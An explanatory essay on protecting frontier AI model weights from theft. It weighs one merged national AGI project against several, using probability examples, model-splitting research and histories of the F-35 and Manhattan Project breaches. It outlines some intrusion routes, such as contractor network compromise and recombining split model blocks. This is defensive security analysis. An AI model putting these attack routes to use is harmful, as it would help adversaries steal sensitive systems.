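A government that keeps its most valuable weights at home still has to decide how many organisations should hold them. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at any intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways a government could run such a project more safely, but takes no position on whether it should exist.

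No country has tried both a single national project and several for advanced AI, so there is no direct evidence about which arrangement would lose more weights, although a single project seems harder to steal from. Both sides rely on argument, simple probability, and analogies with fighter aircraft and the atomic bomb.

### What a merger would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give the fullest analysis of this question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They mostly use "Western" to mean American. The US government could create a single project by merging the existing ones or closing all but the leading one.

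Either way, there would be fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. The remaining project would also have more to spend on security than any single company has now. Because it would work closely with the government, it could probably use the state's best protection.

However, some of the attack surface grows with a project's size. Suppose three companies with 100 employees each merge, and the government then expands the project to 1,000 people. If each employee independently has a 0.01% chance per year of handing the weights to a foreign state, the annual chance that at least one does so rises from about 3% to 9.5%. Limiting access to 50 of the 1,000 would reduce it to about 0.5%, so a larger staff is mainly a problem if everyone has access to the weights.

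A merger could also provoke more serious attacks. The single project would probably have a better model, and rivals would take the merger as a sign that the United States considers AI decisive. They might try harder to steal the weights and start sooner, which would leave less time to build defences.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would have a stronger motive to steal them, and they don't know which effect is larger. They are more confident that merging projects would protect weights from weaker attackers than that it would protect them from China, which has the skill to overcome better defences and would have the strongest reason to try.

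*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) leads to a similar conclusion. It calls security against a superpower implausible and recommends defending against well-funded terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders instead. If that is right, a merger could still prevent many thefts, but probably not theft by a superpower, which the merger's supporters worry about most.

Hadshar and Davidson's tentative best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one organisation rather than because of its effect on security. But they acknowledge that they are not security experts and that they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure enough.

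### The weakest project

Critics of this analysis reply that a group of projects is only as secure as the least secure one. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief needs only one and will go after the least protected.

Suppose three projects have yearly risks of theft of 1%, 2% and 10%. The chance that a thief gets at least one model in a year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 13%. Perfect security at the two better projects would reduce this only to 10%, while cutting the worst project's risk to 2% would reduce it to about 5%. The differences between real companies may be large. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against organised criminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

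Having several targets would not dilute an attacking state's efforts enough to protect them much. A leading state can run a handful of top-priority operations, which is enough to attack every leading American company or to attack the weakest one several times.

However, the weakest project only has to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project could be. If the US government could bring each of the two to five leading companies up to SL4 or SL5, merging them would add little security. This is possible in principle but seems optimistic for the next few years. Two of the leading companies reportedly meet SL3 at best, and the government has a limited number of people who know how to stop a hostile intelligence service.

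The security argument for a single project is strongest in the short term. A government that had to protect an extremely dangerous model next year would find it easier to secure one organisation than five. With several years to prepare, it could set a common standard and close down any company that failed to meet it, or cut that company off from sensitive work.

### Comparing projects at equal capability

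Another objection is that Hadshar and Davidson should compare equally capable models rather than models that exist on the same date. At any given date, a merged project would probably have a better model than separate companies would, so its weights would be more attractive to thieves. But the separate companies would eventually build an equally good model, and thieves would want that one just as much. If the models are equally capable, the merged project's is just as attractive but better defended, so a merger should make theft less likely.

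This is a good objection, because the harm from a theft depends mostly on what the model can do. Stealing a weak model a year early may not matter much. But the objection does not settle the question, for two reasons.

A rival government cannot see exactly how capable American models are, so it has to judge partly by what the United States does. A decision to merge every leading laboratory could convince China that AI is worth an enormous effort, even if the models were no better than before. A merger presented as a way to beat China would probably provoke a stronger response than one presented as a way to make AI safe.

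The other reason is that some defences take a fixed amount of time. If a merger made a model of a given capability available a year earlier, the project would have a year less to construct secure buildings, vet its staff and develop tamper-resistant hardware. A merged project might not be faster, though. A government project could lose time to bureaucracy, and without domestic competitors, pausing to let security catch up would be easier.

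### What separation can contain

The best security argument for several projects is that one break-in need not compromise them all. Rafal Rohozinski, head of the Canadian consultancy SecDev, makes a version of this case in the firm's *Too Big to Secure*. He argues that American companies are building huge, tightly connected systems in which one flaw can affect everyone, while China is building smaller, locally controlled systems that limit the damage from a breach.

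Rohozinski offers this as a strategic opinion and has no data on stolen weights. China is also a poor test of whether separation keeps weights secret, because many of its best models are open and anyone can download them. His general point still applies to a programme with secret models, provided its parts are really separate. Splitting a programme across ten national data centres would do little to contain a breach if they all accepted the same logins.

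Storing sensitive data separately can protect it from theft, but can also reveal secrets in unexpected ways. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, recounts how Chinese hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the US government, many of them from applications for security clearances. The CIA kept its records in another database, so the hackers did not get them. But some CIA officers were posing as diplomats, and China could identify them by looking for diplomats who were missing from the stolen files. The United States had to withdraw officers from several countries.

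Weights are less vulnerable to this kind of inference, since a gap in a list of models does not reveal any parameters. But a thief could infer from the gap that a more important model exists elsewhere.

### Ten sites with a 2% risk

A simple example helps to separate the effects of copying, separation and shared access. Suppose a programme has ten sites, and each has a 2% chance per year of a serious breach, independently of the others. The chance that at least one site suffers a breach is:

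1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The consequences depend on what the sites hold and whether an intruder can move between them.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one model | Expected share of models lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the same model at every site | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| A different model at each site, with separate logins | 18% | 2% | Almost zero |
| A different model at each site, with shared logins that open them all | 18% | 18% | 18% |
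| Everything at one integrated site with a 2% risk | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Separate sites with different models have the same expected loss as one integrated site with a 2% annual risk. The separate sites have a loss in about one year out of five or six, nearly always of just one model, while the integrated site loses all its models once in 50 years on average.

Which is better depends on the models. If they are specialised and similar in value, a programme might prefer frequent small losses to a rare total loss. If any one of them could help someone build a biological weapon, a single theft could be a disaster, and the programme should try to minimise the chance of losing even one. (Shared logins combine the disadvantages, because the programme gets the frequent breaches of ten sites and the total loss of one.)

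An integrated site is unlikely to have exactly the same risk of a breach as each of the ten sites. It is safer than ten sites with full copies only if its own risk is below 18%, so it could attract many more attackers and still meet that condition. Compared with ten sites that hold different models, it has a lower expected loss only if its risk is below 2%.

The same calculation can include Hadshar and Davidson's worry about motive, if we assume that each 2% risk comes from one attack per year and that all ten attackers target the single site after a merger. If that site's defences are no better than before, its risk is also 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, so merging ten full copies into one has not reduced the risk. If the extra money halves each attacker's chance of success to 1%, the risk falls to about 10%. A merger therefore reduces risk only if it improves security by more than enough to offset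 the attacks it draws.

### Flaws that several sites share

The calculation assumes that breaches are independent, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Sites often run the same software on the same chips, buy equipment from the same suppliers and employ contractors who work at several of them. A weakness in any of these could let an attacker into all ten sites in one operation.

Let c be the yearly chance that a shared flaw opens every site, and r the chance of a separate breach at each site in a year without such a flaw. The chance of at least one breach is then:

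P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)¹⁰

If each site's total risk is still 2% but half of it comes from shared flaws, then c is 1%, r is just over 1%, and the chance of at least one breach falls from 18% to about 11%. If all of the risk comes from shared flaws, the chance falls to 2%, because either every site is breached or none is.

Shared flaws therefore make extra copies of one model less harmful than the basic example implies, but they also weaken the protection gained by storing different models separately. When half the risk is shared, the chance of losing all ten models in the same year rises from almost zero to 1%. The expected loss stays at 2%, but the programme can no longer count on losing only one model at a time.

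The choice of equipment should therefore depend on whether the sites hold the same model. If they do, there is a good case for using the most secure software everywhere, because weaker software at any site gives a thief another chance to steal it. If the sites hold different models, some variety in suppliers makes it less likely that a thief could steal them all. Variety is expensive, though, because each additional product needs its own specialists and security updates. A programme that buys three systems but can maintain only one properly would probably become less secure.

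A breach can spread between computing centres without a technical flaw. In 2020, the same intruder broke into separately managed supercomputing centres in Europe because users took their login keys from one centre to another.

### Splitting one model between sites

A programme could also divide a single model so that no site holds a complete copy. If a thief needed the parts from all ten sites, and each site independently had a 2% chance of being breached in a year, the chance of getting them all in one year would be 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 100 quadrillion.

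That number is far too low, because splitting a model protects it only to the extent that the sites holding its parts are secured independently. If half of each site's risk comes from shared flaws, the chance is about 1%, roughly a quadrillion times higher. If shared logins let an intruder at one site into the other nine, the chance goes back to 18%.

A thief may not need every part of a split model. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how hard it is to replace a missing part. They wanted to let several organisations own a model jointly, so that none could run it without the others. One organisation would hold the first layers and pass its results to the next. The cryptographic methods they considered could do the same job, but required at least 24 times as much computation, and in one case more than 1,000 times as much.

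The team trained models to recognise images or play video games, then replaced one part of each with random numbers. They measured how much training it took to repair the model:

hardness = cost of repairing the model / cost of training it the first time

A score of 1 would mean that the remaining parts were useless to a thief. For two image-recognition models, restoring full performance took about 40% of the original training cost, and a thief who would accept a slightly worse model could often get one for much less. The number of missing parameters had little effect, so a programme cannot protect a model simply by keeping back its largest piece.

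The 40% figure is an upper limit for those models, because a thief might find a faster method. The models were also tiny by current standards and were not language models. Even so, the experiment suggests that someone with nine of ten parts might avoid more than half the cost of training. If breaches are independent, a thief is about 490 times as likely to get at least nine parts in one year as to get all ten, though both are extremely unlikely.

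A more serious problem is that an intruder could steal one part this year and another the next, as long as the parts still fit together. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, a company that wants strangers to train models together over the internet without any of them being able to take the finished model.

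Each participant holds a block of layers. Let V be the last set of weights in one block and U the first set in the next, so that data passes through V and then U. At regular intervals, the two participants choose a random matrix T that has an inverse, and change their weights as follows:

V′ = VT and U′ = T⁻¹U

The combined effect stays the same, because V′U′ = VTT⁻¹U = VU. The participants then delete T. A block stolen before the change does not fit one stolen several changes later, so an intruder has to take all the blocks at almost the same time.

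Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two language models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the models worked practically as well as before. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3% and used about 10% more memory. When the team combined mismatched blocks of the larger model, the result initially performed no better than a model with random weights. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch.

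They also identify a weakness. An intruder who can see how the same input looks at the boundary between two blocks at both times can calculate the missing matrix and fit the blocks together with little effort. The team considers this attack impractical and easy to prevent. But an intruder who was also an ordinary user might try it by sending the same questions twice, so a government should have independent experts test whether it works.

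The experiments ran on single machines, and the method assumes that most participants are honest. It would also have drawbacks for a national programme. The model would run only when all ten sites were working, so if each site were independently out of service 1% of the time, the model would be available only about 90% of the time. Safety researchers could not easily inspect the whole model, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. The programme would also have to train the model in pieces from the start and never keep a complete backup, because a thief could steal the backup instead.

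Splitting is therefore promising for organisations that do not trust each other, but it is not ready to protect a government's best model. Keeping few complete copies is much simpler, and a programme can check that it is doing so.

### The F-35 and its contractors

The F-35 fighter is the standard example of a secret project that lost information through its suppliers. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had first entered computer systems connected with the programme in 2007 or earlier. They came in through the networks of two or three contractors, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*. The intruders encrypted the data as they took it, so investigators could not tell exactly what had been stolen.

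A later theft took place much further down the supply chain, at an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. The firm was four levels down in the subcontracting, according to the National Law Review. An intruder broke in in July 2016, and the country's cyber security agency found out only in November, as reported in *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017). The firm lost about 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35, a surveillance aircraft, submarines and warships. A model with 15 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up the same amount of space.

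The Australian Cyber Security Centre's case study of a small contractor (ACSC, 2017) describes a fairly ordinary intrusion. The attacker exploited an internet-facing server, used an administrator's credentials to move through the network, and installed tools to keep control of it. The centre explains that spies target contractors because government networks are harder to enter, and a contractor's trusted connection may lead into one.

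Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, argues that China stole F-35 designs by attacking less secure companies working on the aircraft and using them to reach others, even though the United States had strong reasons to protect it. He sees a similar risk for AI companies, which also depend on many suppliers, because a weakness at any supplier may give an attacker a way in.

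The thefts are good evidence that attackers look for weak partners, but weaker evidence that fewer, larger organisations would have kept the designs safe, because hackers got into the largest ones too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack* reports that Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to a conspiracy that had targeted major American defence contractors for years. Segal writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that Su's group stole about 630,000 files on a military transport aircraft from Boeing, as well as data on the F-35 and F-22.

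The same history also supports separation. The 2009 intruders did not reach the most sensitive F-35 data, on flight controls and sensors, because the programme kept it on computers with no internet connection. The Australian government described the data from the small firm as commercially sensitive but not classified, according to the National Law Review. The programme could not protect everything it shared with its suppliers, but it seems to have kept its most important secrets from these intruders.

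An AI programme should find it easier than an aircraft programme to limit suppliers' access to sensitive material. A company that makes part of a wing needs some of the drawings, but a company that supplies cooling equipment or training data never needs the model weights. The main exceptions are cloud providers and companies that adapt or run the model.

For suppliers that do need access to a system, the ACSC compares three ways of working with an outside IT company. It rates the risk as low if the company's staff work inside the customer's network with no connection to their employer's, high if they connect through a machine exposed to the internet, and extreme if nothing separates the two networks. A laboratory that holds weights could reasonably require its suppliers to send technicians to the site.

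### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was much more centralised than the F-35 programme. It had a single military commander and employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the authorities checked workers' backgrounds, separated working groups and closely monitored communication at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

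Soviet intelligence still had at least three sources at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, passed on information about the plutonium bomb without knowing about each other. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied sketches of parts. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American design, in August 1949. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950.

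A single project does not guarantee secrecy. Centralising the Manhattan Project may even have made Soviet spies more useful, because everything they needed was in one project and Moscow could check their accounts against each other. But several competing bomb projects would each have needed physicists, and Soviet intelligence might have recruited some of them as well. We cannot tell from this history which arrangement would have lost fewer secrets.

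The Manhattan Project shows how much security depends on access within a project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted strict separation between groups. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to let the scientists there discuss their work more freely, because they had to solve difficult problems quickly. This probably sped up the bomb, but it also allowed Fuchs to learn far more than his task required. Greenglass had a narrower job and could reveal much less.

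Fuchs arrived with a group of British scientists, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. A modern programme could have the same weakness, because a project that accepts a partner's checks takes on that partner's risks, however strict its own checks are.

The comparison works better for methods than for weights, because Fuchs could carry the essential facts about the bomb in his head or on a few sheets of paper. A single well-run project could protect its weights fairly well and still have one researcher disclose the ideas behind them.

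Strict vetting would also be harder today. AI Frontiers reports that, by one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China. Government background checks can take months or years, and a single project that required everyone to have full clearance might lose many of its best people to companies elsewhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that protecting against a superpower would involve moving the remaining staff to an isolated place, which would drive more away.

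Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that SL5 does not require the whole organisation to work in a secure facility. A project could impose the strictest rules only on the small group that needs to read the full weights, and so could a private company. This part of the Manhattan Project's security therefore does not depend on a merger.

### Government help without a merger

The government could give several companies much of the protection that a single project would receive. Gekker and colleagues describe two ways it could help with vetting. It could extend its ordinary security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or run a shorter investigation of links to foreign intelligence without granting a clearance. A company with cleared staff could also receive classified warnings about the groups trying to attack it.

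AI companies could also warn each other quickly without merging. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar channel could let one laboratory warn the others before an attacker reached them.

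These measures would improve protection at separate companies and would be politically easier than a merger. They would not give anyone the power to order a company to delete its spare copies of a model, shut down a badly run site or stop using a supplier. The government would need new laws or firm contracts to get that power, while the head of a single project could give such orders directly.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest an arrangement between one project and several, in which a central project would only train and safety-test the basic model, while many private companies adapt it and sell access. They intend this to limit the central project's power, but its effect on security depends on how the companies get the model. If they adapt it through an interface, the weights can stay in one place. If five companies each receive a copy, and each of the six holders has an independent 2% annual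 risk of theft, the annual chance of the model being stolen rises from 2% to about 11%.

Another of their proposals would deliberately spread weights to stop the leading project from getting too far ahead. The government could make that project sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would help prevent a monopoly, but it would also let thieves target any buyer to steal a fairly advanced model. The government could reduce that risk by allowing sales only to companies that meet a set security level, or by requiring the leader to offer cheap access through an interface instead.
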